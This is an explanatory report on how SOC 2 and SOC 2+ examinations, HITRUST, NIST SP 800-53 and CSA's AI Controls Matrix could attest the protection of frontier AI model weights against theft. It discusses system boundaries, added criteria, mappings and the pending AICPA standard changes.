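# Using SOC 2+ examinations to attest model-weight security requirements

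## What SOC 2 reports cover and why model weights raise a new question

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, a certified public accountant (CPA) examines the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and the information in them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. Companies that sell software or computing over the internet commission these examinations largely because their customers ask for them. A bank that wants to keep records on another firm's servers can rarely inspect the servers itself, so it reads the accountant's report. In a SOC 2+ examination, the accountant also reports on matters beyond the AICPA's criteria, such as the requirements of a health-care security framework or a government catalogue of controls.

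Developers of the most capable AI models already commission SOC 2 examinations. Other organizations have written requirements specifically for protecting those models' weights. The research organization RAND defines five security levels for this protection, and governments have issued their own guidance. Whether an accountant could examine a developer against such requirements depends first on what a SOC 2 report covers and leaves out.

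### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. The weights are then stored in files, and anyone with those files and sufficiently powerful servers can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the security problem concerns those who keep them private.

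The theft of weights differs from an ordinary breach, in which an intruder copies a cloud company's customer records. Those records are about the customers, who suffer most of the harm. The customers have some redress because they have a contract with the company and can leave it or sue it. Nobody can make the thief return the records, but customers can limit the damage by changing their passwords, and their banks can cancel card numbers.

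When someone steals model weights, they are taking mainly the developer's property. Its customers may lose nothing, since the theft can leave their files untouched and the service running. The people most at risk are third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the thief prepares with the model's help. They have no contract with the developer and no say in its security spending. The developer has a strong commercial incentive to guard its weights, but that incentive reflects only its own potential loss, and the loss to third parties could be far larger.

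A stolen copy also keeps working. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The copy loses value as newer models overtake it, but the developer can do little to speed this up. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on preventing theft.

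### The parts of the report

AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* lists three components of a Type 2 SOC 2 report. The company's management writes a description of the system that provides the service. Management also signs an assertion that the description is fair, that the controls in it were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period. The service auditor (the CPA firm) gives an opinion on the same points and lists its tests of the controls and the results.

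Most companies share their SOC 2 reports only with customers and partners, but anyone can read METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025). METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities; it does not train frontier models. In the report, its management describes the platform on which it runs those tests, including the cloud services, software suppliers, staff roles and classes of data. The system boundary includes supporting systems such as secrets management and alerting but excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. Management's assertion takes up one page. The auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, then gives a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations.

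METR's SOC 2 report is Type 1, so the opinion covers only the design of the controls on one day, August 1, 2025. The opinion is that the controls would do their job if they operated effectively that day. Insight Assurance lists the controls but reports no tests of whether they worked. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor tests this over several months or a year. The difference matters considerably for model weights because a thief needs to copy them only once. For example, limiting access to five people now gives little protection if forty people could read the weight files last March.

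These documents use the phrase "reasonable assurance" throughout, in two ways. The controls should give reasonable assurance that the company keeps its commitments, and the auditor gathers enough evidence to be reasonably sure that the controls do this. In both cases, the phrase means high confidence but not certainty. Insight Assurance adds the usual warnings that people make mistakes, that others find ways around controls, and that a design that is adequate now may become inadequate when conditions change.

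The AICPA restricts a SOC 2 report to the company and to readers who understand the system, its risks and how the controls address them. Current and prospective customers, business partners and informed regulators can qualify. METR's report carries such a restriction, although METR has posted it on its website. For the general public, a company can commission a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed account of tests. People whom a stolen model might harm are not among the intended readers of a SOC 2 report, and a SOC 3 report would not show them the evidence behind the auditor's opinion.

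### Criteria, points of focus and controls

A criterion is the benchmark the auditor measures against. A point of focus is attached to a criterion and illustrates what a company might consider in meeting it. A control is what the company actually does.

The benchmarks come from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The company chooses which of the five categories in the title its report covers. A set of common criteria, numbered with the prefix CC, addresses topics from board conduct to access rights, monitoring and software changes. The security category uses only these common criteria, and each of the other four adds its own.

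Criterion CC6.7 is probably the most relevant to the theft of a large file. It requires a company to limit the sending, moving and removal of information to authorized users and processes, and to protect the information as it moves, but it doesn't specify how. The AICPA lists four points of focus under it: data loss prevention tools, which restrict what people can send out; encryption of data in transit; protection of removable media such as USB drives; and protection of mobile devices. METR lists three controls under this criterion. It encrypts portable devices, manages mobile devices through a central system, and uses secure protocols when it sends confidential data over public networks. Insight Assurance found the design of METR's controls suitable even though they don't include data loss prevention under this criterion.

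The auditor was within the rules, because the AICPA explains that some points of focus may not suit a given company and that management may adapt them or consider other matters instead. Using the criteria does not require anyone to check that the company addresses each point. *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), by the accounting firm EY, repeats this advice and explains that the AICPA's latest revision, in 2022, added and clarified points of focus without changing the criteria. More changes are coming, and KPMG expects them to cover emerging technologies such as AI. If the AICPA added a point of focus about model weights, developers would have to consider whether it applied to them, but they could meet the criterion in some other way. A separate criterion about weights would be much harder to avoid, because the auditor would have to reach a conclusion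 on it.

### How a clean opinion can leave the weights out

Many of the criteria, including CC6.7, contain the words "to meet the entity's objectives", and their meaning depends on the kind of examination. The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and its system requirements, which describe how the system must work for the company to honour those commitments, obey the law and follow industry guidelines. The AICPA gives the example of CC6.4, which covers physical access to data centres and similar places. In a SOC 2 examination, the company must restrict this access to meet its commitments and system requirements. In a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which usually covers a whole organization, the same criterion refers to the cybersecurity objectives the organization has set for itself.

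Companies' commitments to customers tend to concern the customers themselves. METR's include restricting users to the information they need, looking for intruders and vulnerabilities, following a set procedure for incidents, and encrypting customer data. A developer could make the same commitments for its chatbot service while management's description of the system excluded its research cluster. If someone then copied the newest model's weights from that cluster, the developer could still have kept every commitment that year, and the auditor could correctly issue a clean opinion.

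In this example, the system boundary largely determines what the report covers. METR properly leaves out its own sandboxes because they do not provide the service. But model weights exist in more places than the servers that handle customer requests. Developers also have copies on training clusters, in backups and in research environments, and the most valuable weights may belong to a model not yet released to any customer.

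Suppliers can fall outside the examination too. METR lists no control of its own for physical access, because Amazon Web Services runs the data centres, and Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls. The AICPA calls this the carve-out method and allows it as an alternative to including the supplier. A developer that rents its computing could likewise leave the physical security of the machines to be covered in another company's report.

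The criteria can cover model weights. The AICPA's definition of confidential information includes trade secrets and intellectual property, and weights that a developer keeps private are surely both. Service commitments can include public statements, so a developer's public promise to customers to protect its weights would help bring them into the examination. System requirements can also come from laws and industry guidelines. EY advises companies to ask whether security frameworks they have adopted amount to service commitments, and the same question would arise for a developer that adopted a standard for weight security. In each case, however, management first decides whether to include weights. Customers could press for their inclusion, but they have more reason to ask about their own data.

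Some of the ordinary controls also help protect weights because they make any theft harder. These include quarterly access reviews, timely patching, background checks on new staff and two-factor login. A clean SOC 2 opinion is therefore some evidence that a developer runs its security competently, but poor evidence about how hard its weights are to steal. Two developers could hold equally clean opinions while one lets a dozen employees read the weight files and the other lets a thousand.

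### What the developers publish about their own reports

OpenAI gives the most detail. According to its *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and includes security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, every category except processing integrity. The previous report covered only the first six months of 2025, before OpenAI moved to twelve-month periods. According to OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, the products in scope are the API Platform (through which other companies build on its models), the Codex assistant, and the ChatGPT versions for enterprises, education, health care and teachers. The portal's notices about the reports do not mention weights. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page states a commitment to protecting its "models" along with customer data and products, but its description of the SOC 2 examination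 names only the API and the ChatGPT business services.

Anthropic states on a support page that it has SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The page does not specify the period or categories covered, and does not mention model weights. Texas certifies cloud services for its state agencies. The service description in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise and the API in a "production environment" (where customers' requests run) that has undergone a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment. The description mentions that each customer's data is kept separate, but does not specify whether the examination covered the systems on which Anthropic trains its models.

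Google issues its main cloud reports every quarter. All are Type 2 and cover the preceding twelve months. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page lists many services in scope, including Gemini Code Assist, NotebookLM for enterprise and the generative AI offered on its agent platform. Google (2025) announced that the Gemini app and the Gemini features in Workspace also have SOC 2 reports. The cloud page names the five categories a SOC 2 report can cover but does not specify which ones Google chose. It describes the controls as protecting customer data and does not mention model weights.

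The reports themselves may still cover weights. A website notice is unlikely to describe individual controls, and the confidentiality category in OpenAI's report could include some that protect weights. A customer with access to one of these reports could check whether management lists the protection of weights among its principal commitments, whether the boundary includes the training and research systems, and whether any control names the weight files. The public pages do show that the developers offer the reports to reassure business customers about how their data is handled.

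A reader concerned about stolen models needs an audit against different criteria. The AICPA allows criteria to be added to a SOC 2 examination if they are suitable for an auditor to measure against. Can added criteria make the examination cover the model weights themselves, wherever the developer keeps them?

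## How criteria are added to a SOC 2 examination

A developer can add criteria about its model weights to a SOC 2 examination, but the auditor tests those criteria only within the system boundary. To cover copies of the weights outside that boundary, such as those on an excluded research cluster, the developer has to widen the boundary or ask the auditor to report on something besides the controls in the system description.

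### Additional criteria and additional subject matter

The subject matter of an examination is what the auditor reports on. In an ordinary SOC 2 examination, this is management's description of the system and the controls in it. According to AICPA's *SOC 2® + Additional Subject Matter*, a company can ask for extra criteria, extra subject matter with its own criteria, or both.

Suppose a developer adds a criterion that no more than 20 people can read the weights of an unreleased model. The auditor still reports on the developer's controls but now also measures them against this additional criterion, which isn't one of the trust services criteria.

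The developer could also list every place where it held a copy of the weights on March 31 and ask the auditor to report on the list. The list would be additional subject matter. Because it isn't a control, the auditor couldn't evaluate it against the trust services criteria and would need additional criteria, such as completeness and accuracy. The auditor would also have to look for copies that the developer had missed. As AICPA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019) explains, the auditor then reports on whether the additional subject matter accords with the additional criteria.

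The AICPA's examples of additional subject matter include the floor area of a company's buildings and historical data on the availability of its computers. Its examples of additional criteria include the security requirements of HIPAA and an industry group's catalogue of cloud controls.

A developer that wanted the report to cover its model weights fully would probably need both the limit on how many people have access and the list of where copies are stored. A limit of 20 people means little if a forgotten backup holds another copy, which checking the list could reveal. But the list alone does not show how well the developer guards each place. The labels are not a reliable guide to what a report contains. Schellman's *Why Add Additional SOC 2 Criteria?* (2022), a CPA firm's guide for companies, uses "additional criteria" for every addition to a SOC 2 examination, for simplicity.

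If a law or contract required a developer to protect its weights, the auditor could report that the developer's controls met criteria taken from that law or contract. For a report that the developer had complied with the law or contract itself, the AICPA directs auditors to a separate compliance standard, AT-C section 315, and explains that they generally do not use the trust services criteria.

### Suitable and available criteria

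Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains the layers of the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern how auditors carry out examinations. AT-C section 105 applies to every attestation engagement. The 200 series contains rules for each level of service, and its section 205 covers examinations in which the company makes a written assertion, as in a SOC 2 examination. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects, such as compliance.

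An auditor can use added criteria only if they are suitable, which means relevant, objective, measurable and complete. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* (Colby, 2020) lists these four properties for the current standards. AICPA's *Attest Engagements*, an older standard, has the same four and explains them in more detail. The AT-C sections replaced it for reports dated on or after May 1, 2017 (Journal of Accountancy).

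Relevant criteria bear on the subject matter. Under the international framework for assurance engagements, they also help the report's intended readers make decisions, according to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales. Objective criteria are free from bias. A criterion that counted only the break-ins a developer had noticed would probably not be objective, because it would favour a developer that didn't look for them.

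Criteria are measurable if competent people who apply them should ordinarily reach much the same answer, whether in numbers or in words. The AICPA tells auditors to turn down an engagement if the criteria are too vague or subjective for this, although it accepts that auditors use judgement and will sometimes disagree. Complete criteria leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. For example, criteria that covered copying over a network but ignored stolen drives could not support a conclusion that the developer protects its weights against theft.

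None of the four properties concerns how demanding a criterion is. In an example from the AICPA, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether customers are satisfied with the handling of their complaints, and another by how many purchases they make in the next three months. Both criteria can be suitable. Similarly, one developer could add a criterion that limits access to its weights to 20 people, another could set the limit at 500, and an auditor could accept either. The company that commissions the examination decides whether the criteria suit its purposes, so readers have to read the criteria to find out how much security they require.

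How an auditor judges whether criteria are suitable depends on who issued them. Criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated for the purpose. These include the trust services criteria, which the AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee issued after publishing drafts for public comment. Under the older standard, auditors ordinarily also accept criteria from other expert groups that follow a similar process.

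Companies, industry associations and others can write criteria without such a process, but the auditor then has to assess them against all four properties. An auditor who finds them unsuitable should decline the engagement, as the Journal of Accountancy explained when an earlier version of the rules was introduced. Criteria that a single developer wrote for model weights would have to pass this assessment.

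The AICPA recently issued criteria for another new subject, stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers hold assets to keep each token's value equal to a unit of ordinary money. It released draft criteria for controls over stablecoins on June 12, 2025, took comments until August 11 (AICPA, 2025), and published the final version in early 2026. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA urges use of its stablecoin criteria in GENIUS Act rulemaking*, the AICPA considers its criteria suitable for the examinations that the GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires of issuers. The process took less than a year from draft to final criteria, but the AICPA had an unusually strong reason to finish because the law guaranteed work for auditors.

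The report's readers must also have access to the criteria. The AICPA allows the company to publish them or include them in its assertion, and allows the auditor to print them in the report. Criteria that most readers already understand, such as a distance in feet, don't need to be published. If only certain people can see the criteria, the auditor has to restrict the report to those people. This could matter for model weights because a thief might learn from detailed criteria which defences to expect. A developer could keep the details private, but it could then show the report to fewer people.

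### What changes in the report

ATPI's Type 2 report (2025) covers the travel company's booking system. The report uses the term "applicable trust services criteria" for the AICPA's security and availability criteria, and measures ATPI's controls against them. A SOC 2+ report needs a second term for the added criteria and must use it in every part that relies on them.

Colby explains that the company and the auditor, and sometimes third parties, agree on the criteria before the work starts and typically record them in the engagement letter. A developer adding weight-security criteria should also have the letter state which version applies, since whoever maintains the criteria could revise them during a twelve-month examination.

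Management then has to extend its description of the system to cover the systems and controls that bear on the added criteria. For weights, these could include the storage that holds the files, the tools that record who opens them, and the research cluster if the boundary includes it. The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* still apply to the extended description.

Management now asserts that the controls met the added criteria as well as the trust services criteria. If the developer has added a list of copies, management also asserts that the list is complete and accurate. An auditor cannot perform an AT-C 205 examination without a written assertion, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota society of CPAs. The developer's management must therefore take written responsibility for the report's claims about the weights.

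The auditor's opinion names the added criteria and gives a conclusion on them. According to Schellman, the auditor tests the added criteria in the same way as the SOC 2 criteria, in both Type 1 and Type 2 examinations, and reports the results together.

The table of controls and tests gains rows for the added criteria. The extract below is invented, and W1 is the added criterion.

| Criterion | Control | Auditor's test | Result |
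|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.3: the company grants and removes access according to people's roles | Managers approve each request to read the weights | Inspected 25 of the year's 140 approvals | No exceptions |
| W1: no more than 20 people can read the weights of an unreleased model | The security team counts readers each month and removes any above the limit | Counted readers on 12 dates | 31 people had access on two dates |

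### When a developer meets only the trust services criteria

In the extract, the developer meets CC6.3 but probably fails W1. Managers approved every request in the sample, and everyone they approved may have had a reason to see the weights. The trust services criteria set no maximum number of people with access, so the auditor could conclude that the developer met them. But the managers approved more people than W1 allows.

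A developer can still meet a criterion when the table lists an exception. The auditor has to decide whether the exception is material, meaning serious enough to affect a reader's decisions. If the security team had made one monthly count a day late, the auditor might list the exception and still find that the developer met W1. The auditor would find it much harder to dismiss eleven people over the limit on two of the twelve dates.

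If the failure is material, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion on the added criteria. If it affects only one or two of them, the auditor would normally qualify the opinion with words such as "except for". Widespread failure would lead to an adverse opinion, which states that the developer did not meet the criteria. In either case, the auditor can still reach a clean conclusion on the trust services criteria, because the auditor measures the controls against each set separately. The opinion could state that the controls met the trust services criteria for security but did not meet criterion W1. However, a control may serve both sets, so one failure can affect both results. If managers had approved requests without reading them, the developer might have failed CC6.3 too.

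The qualification would appear in the same report that the developer gives to its business customers. Some customers might read it as a warning about their own data, even though the auditor found no fault with the controls that protect that data. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to add only criteria they already expect to meet, and to prefer a generous limit to a strict one.

### Mapping tables, opinions and certificates

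A developer might advertise a SOC 2 report "with" a weight-security standard when the report only includes a mapping table, which pairs the standard's requirements with similar SOC 2 criteria. Management can attach this table without asking the auditor to examine it, in which case the auditor might write, "Management prepared the mapping in Section 5, and we express no opinion on it." The table can help customers find relevant parts of the report, but it is not evidence that the developer meets the standard.

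Two mappings of the same documents can differ widely. The AICPA mapped its 61 criteria to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and found 385 related pairs. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* used AI models to rate each criterion three times, and its mapping includes only 135 of those pairs (35%). The mappings differ at least partly because the AICPA set out to list every related control. A related control can contain requirements that the SOC 2 criterion lacks, so a company can meet the criterion without implementing the whole control.

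When the auditor's opinion covers the added criteria, the auditor has tested the controls against them and takes responsibility for the conclusion. A short version of such an opinion might read: "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively throughout the year to meet the weight-security criteria, version 2." A buyer can check by looking for the criteria's name in the opinion. If the name appears only in an attached table, the opinion does not cover the added criteria.

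A certificate comes from the organization that runs a framework, or from a certification body, and follows that organization's rules. It might read, "The Institute certifies that the company meets its weight-security standard until June 30, 2028." A company can obtain one alongside its SOC 2 report, as some do with the health-care framework HITRUST, but the auditor's opinion does not cover the certificate. Some programmes combine the two processes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026), for example, covers both the SOC 2+ examination and submitting its results to the industry group's registry. A registry entry can confirm that an examination took place, but a buyer needs the report to see what the auditor tested and found.

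### A stand-alone examination

A developer can have an auditor examine its weight security without a SOC 2 report by commissioning a separate examination under AT-C 205. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* describes the auditor's task as obtaining reasonable assurance and then giving an opinion on either the subject matter or management's assertion about it. The criteria must still be suitable and available, but the developer does not have to build the examination around a service it provides to customers and the commitments it made to them.

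The stand-alone examination could still use the AICPA's trust services criteria. The AICPA designed them for use on a whole company, a division, a function or "a particular type of information", and model weights could be one such type. The criteria's phrase "to meet the entity's objectives" would then refer to the objectives of this examination, such as preventing the theft of weights. The developer could also add stricter criteria.

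A SOC 2+ is probably simpler than separate reports when the weights sit on the same systems as the customer service and the same controls protect both. Schellman, which sells these examinations, says the company deals with one auditor, who can test both sets of criteria together, and may pay considerably less. These savings shrink if the most valuable weights are on a research cluster with its own staff and access rules, because the auditor can reuse fewer tests.

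For such a cluster, a stand-alone examination would usually be simpler. It would also suit a developer whose main reader is a government or an insurer with little interest in the chatbot service. If the criteria are public and general readers can understand them, the developer may be able to publish the report so that people other than its customers can see the result. A failure would stay out of the report that the developer shows to customers. This might make developers more willing to attempt strict criteria, but it would also help them keep a bad result private.

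A stand-alone examination can also be a direct examination under AT-C section 206, in which the auditor measures the subject matter without needing a written assertion from management that the company has measured it. *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services*, by Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, explains that the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued the standard for these examinations in September 2020, effective for reports dated from June 15, 2022. According to MNCPA, the board recognized that companies can struggle to make such assertions about new and complex subjects. Weight security is new and complex, so a developer might find this option attractive. The disadvantage for readers is that the developer's managers would not have to state in writing that its weights are secure.

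### The proposed changes to the standards

The rules for all these examinations may change. The Auditing Standards Board published proposed revisions to AT-C 105, AT-C 205 and related sections in February and March 2026. AICPA (2026) explained that clients increasingly ask auditors to report on subjects beyond financial statements, including cybersecurity. The comment period closed on June 30 with 23 responses (AICPA, *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability*, 2026). The board discussed them in August but had not issued a final standard by August 22 (Bright Defense, *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, 2026). The AICPA expects to adopt the changes in 2027.

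The proposals would change how auditors work, but not the trust services criteria. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that auditors would have to assess risks more thoroughly, including the risk of fraud, and follow fuller rules on what counts as reliable evidence. The board also proposes requirements for using the work of specialists management has hired and information on which someone else has already reported. Both could affect an examination of weight security, because a developer might rely on outside engineers to assess its hardware and on a cloud company's audit report for the physical security of its data centres.

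The revised standards would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. An auditor could use the new AT-C 205 earlier, but only together with the new AT-C 105, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A separate change to the AICPA's ethics rules applies to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Bright Defense reports that this change excludes the auditor's external specialists from the definition of the engagement team, which affects how firms apply the independence rules. Few CPA firms are likely to have experts in model-weight security on staff, so many would need to hire external specialists.

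## Existing SOC 2+ programmes

CPA firms already perform SOC 2+ examinations with criteria from health care, government and the cloud industry. Some owners of those criteria have recently written requirements for AI systems, and in October 2026 the AICPA announced an AI offering with a start-up. None of these programmes deals specifically with model weights. A developer could still borrow their procedures and perhaps some of their requirements, so it matters who controls the criteria, who may assess a company against them, what the auditor signs and what outsiders can see.

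### HITRUST's framework and its certificate

HITRUST is a US company that started in health care and now works in many industries. Its security framework, the HITRUST CSF, combines requirements from many laws and standards. A software company whose customers ask about HITRUST can offer them a SOC 2 + HITRUST report, a HITRUST certificate or both.

For a SOC 2 + HITRUST report, a CPA firm measures the company's controls against the trust services criteria and the HITRUST requirements, and signs an opinion that covers both. HITRUST has mapped its framework to the trust services criteria, which helps the auditor find controls it can test once for both purposes. The CPA firm, not HITRUST, is responsible for the opinion.

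To get the certificate, the company hires a HITRUST-accredited assessor to test and score its controls. HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before deciding whether to issue the certificate. The scoring relies largely on averages across groups of requirements, so a company can pass with some weaknesses. In a SOC 2+ examination, the auditor instead lists each exception and decides whether it is material. This would be an advantage for model weights, because good scores for staff training should not make up for a weight file that hundreds of people can copy.

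Many CPA firms are also HITRUST assessors, but HITRUST's *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification* forbids any use of the framework or its components, so a CPA firm presumably needs HITRUST's agreement to use them as criteria. An organization that owned weight-security criteria could also require a licence, for example to exclude auditors who lack the necessary technical skill.

### HITRUST's AI requirements and the theft of weights

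HITRUST offers an AI security certificate as an add-on to its main certificates. It lasts one or two years, depending on which main certificate the company holds. A company has to meet up to 44 AI requirements, and HITRUST lists 13 threats that these requirements address.

HITRUST places the threat "Model extraction and theft" among input-based attacks, alongside prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers, which produces an approximate copy without accessing the weight files. Some of HITRUST's requirements, such as limiting the rate of queries and the precision of outputs, make this harder, but they would not stop an employee from copying the weight files to a portable drive.

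Other requirements do apply to the files. Their titles include "Restrict access to AI models", "Restrict access to the AI engineering environment and AI code" and "Encrypt AI assets at rest". These are sensible starting points for weight security, but each leaves a lot unaddressed. Encryption at rest, for example, protects the weights on a stolen drive but gives much less protection against an intruder who controls the server running the model, because that server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them. HITRUST also includes a requirement to back up AI assets, which protects a company against losing its model but creates another copy that could be stolen.

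HITRUST wrote the requirements for a wide range of companies, and even a company with a rule-based system, which has no learned weights, can apply for the certificate. Requirements that suit such a company are unlikely to be strict enough for a developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services.

Another difficulty is that a HITRUST certificate would probably not cover the weights of an unreleased model on a training cluster. HITRUST certifies organizations that provide an AI application or platform, but not the function that develops the AI, and it excludes software that is "built but not installed". OpenAI or Anthropic could apply as a platform provider, but the certificate would cover the deployed system.

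Many companies that do qualify never hold any weights. HITRUST gives the example of a firm that sells a tool for summarizing online reviews with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The firm counts as an AI provider although it did not train or adjust the model. It would "inherit" some controls from OpenAI, relying on OpenAI's assessed controls instead of operating its own. HITRUST estimates that health-care companies may be able to inherit up to 85% of an assessment's requirements from a certified cloud provider.

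Inheritance could help a developer that rents computing from a cloud company, because it brings the company's results into the developer's assessment. Under the carve-out method in a SOC 2 report, by contrast, the reader has to obtain the cloud company's report separately. With inheritance, the developer would still have to check that the cloud company's assessment covered the data centre and the machines that hold the weights.

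HITRUST's eligibility limits apply only to its own certificate. In a SOC 2+ examination, management sets the system boundary under the AICPA's rules. With HITRUST's permission, a developer could therefore include its training cluster within that boundary and ask a CPA firm to test the same AI requirements there.

### NIST SP 800-53

NIST SP 800-53 is free for anyone to use. The catalogue contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements, which are additions that strengthen a control. US federal agencies must use it for most of their systems. NIST is preparing overlays that adapt it to AI.

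NIST does not certify private companies that follow its SP 800-53 catalogue or accredit auditors to examine them. For a SOC 2 + NIST SP 800-53 report, a company can hire any CPA firm with the necessary competence. The firm signs an opinion on both sets of criteria, and the company decides which eligible readers receive the report. NIST plays no part in the examination and keeps no list of the companies that have had one.

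This arrangement is cheap and flexible, but readers can tell little about a report's content from its name. A company selects the controls the auditor will use. It may start from one of NIST's three baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Many controls also contain blanks for the company to fill in. One requires a company to review its user accounts at a frequency it sets, so weekly and yearly reviews could both meet it.

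The enhancement most relevant to weight theft is probably SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". It requires a company to prevent information from being moved out of a system without permission, and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses, for example by having staff try to smuggle out a harmless file. None of the three baselines includes this enhancement or AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve certain sensitive actions. Those actions could include copying weights. A developer could therefore add the whole high-impact baseline to its SOC 2 examination and still leave out two of the most useful requirements for protecting its weights.

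A developer could add both enhancements by name and fill in the blanks with strict values. Its auditor could then test against recognized government text, which readers could look up. But the developer would still choose how often to run exfiltration tests, and readers would have to find that frequency in the report to know how demanding the requirement was.

### Why a mapping does not show compliance

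The mapping between SP 800-53 and the trust services criteria comes from the AICPA. NIST keeps a catalogue of mappings that others have registered, and Open Security Architecture found none for the trust services criteria there on November 1, 2026. An auditor can use the AICPA's mapping to plan tests, since it identifies NIST controls that may matter for each criterion. The mapping is much weaker as evidence that a company with a clean SOC 2 opinion meets those controls.

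The AICPA's 385 pairs average about six controls for each of its 61 criteria, while the 135 that also appear in Open Security Architecture's mapping average about two. Open Security Architecture used three AI raters working separately and listed a control when at least two chose it. This guards against one rater's odd choices, but AI models can share the same mistakes, so the smaller number does not prove that the AICPA's other 250 pairs are wrong. The difference shows how much the result depends on the mapper's test for a match, and a developer eager to claim compliance could choose the more generous mapping.

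Open Security Architecture also estimates how much of each SOC 2 criterion a company would meet by implementing the listed NIST controls. A developer that has a SOC 2 report and wants to claim that it follows SP 800-53 needs the reverse estimates, which can be very different. Suppose a criterion requires a company to restrict entry to a room, and a control requires a lock, a guard and a visitor log. A company with all three would fully meet the criterion. A company with only a lock might also meet it, but would have only one of the three things the control requires.

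The same gap exists between CC6.7, on the movement of information, and SC-7(10), the enhancement on exfiltration. SC-7(10) includes exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get a file out to see whether anyone notices. None of the three controls that METR lists under CC6.7 includes such a test, so a company could have those controls and a clean opinion on CC6.7 without ever running one.

Even if two mapped requirements had identical wording, a clean opinion on one would not cover a research cluster outside the SOC 2 boundary.

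These losses add up when someone chains mappings. Suppose a weight-security standard maps its rule on copying weights to a NIST control, and the AICPA maps that control to CC6.7. A developer could then present its clean opinion on CC6.7 as support for the rule. But the rule might require two people to approve every copy, the NIST control might require only one, and the developer might have met CC6.7 by encrypting its laptops. The auditor would not have tested any part of the rule, even though each mapping links related requirements.

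Mappings also go out of date. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA is consulting on new trust services criteria. The draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some, add others and reword the rest where needed for consistency. Comments close on January 15, 2027. If the AICPA adopts the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, although companies could use them earlier. Anyone who maps weight-security requirements to the current criteria would then have to redo at least part of the mapping.

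The draft also adds points of focus on AI. According to Umesh, these cover how companies govern and monitor AI, attacks through prompts or poisoned data, the handling of training data, telling people when output comes from AI, and the risks of automated decisions. They do not include weight theft. Companies also do not have to meet points of focus individually, so a developer that wants an auditor to reach a conclusion on weight theft will probably still need added criteria under the 2027 version.

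### STAR Attestation and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry group, runs the programme that most closely resembles a SOC 2+ on AI security. Its STAR programme lets cloud companies show customers how they meet the CSA's security requirements. A company can publish a self-assessment, obtain a STAR Certification from a certification body or commission a STAR Attestation from a CPA firm.

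A STAR Attestation is a SOC 2+ examination whose added criteria come from CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for cloud services. CSA has mapped the matrix to the trust services criteria. The CPA firm tests the company's controls against both sets of criteria and signs the report. The company then submits material to CSA for its public registry.

CSA has extended this approach to AI with its AI Controls Matrix, which keeps the general structure of the cloud catalogue and adds a domain on model security. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 domains. An ordinary security examination covers the 33 criteria in the AICPA's security category, so including the full matrix would add more than seven controls per criterion. Some of these controls would overlap with tests the auditor already performs, and some might not apply to a particular company.

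The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for CPAs, released on March 5, 2026, apply to both the original STAR Attestation and STAR for AI. They cover the CPA's competence, professional requirements and ethical standards, and the scope of the examination. Guidance on competence is particularly important for AI because an accountant who can test whether managers approved access requests may not know how a training cluster stores copies of a model. The guidelines establish a procedure for AI attestations, but they are not evidence that a developer has completed one, let alone one that covers the weights of an unreleased model.

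The AI Controls Matrix goes further on theft than the AICPA's draft. CSA links its controls to categories of threat, including "model theft". It also distinguishes the responsibilities of model providers from those of companies that build applications on the models. This fits developers better than HITRUST's rules do, because it gives the company that holds the weights a defined role.

However, a link between a control and model theft means only that the control is relevant. Background checks and disk encryption are both relevant, but a developer could have both and still lose its weights to an employee with a legitimate password. The matrix is a catalogue for the whole AI industry. A developer could use the controls linked to model theft as a first draft of weight criteria, but would need to add limits and tests that reflect the attackers it expects.

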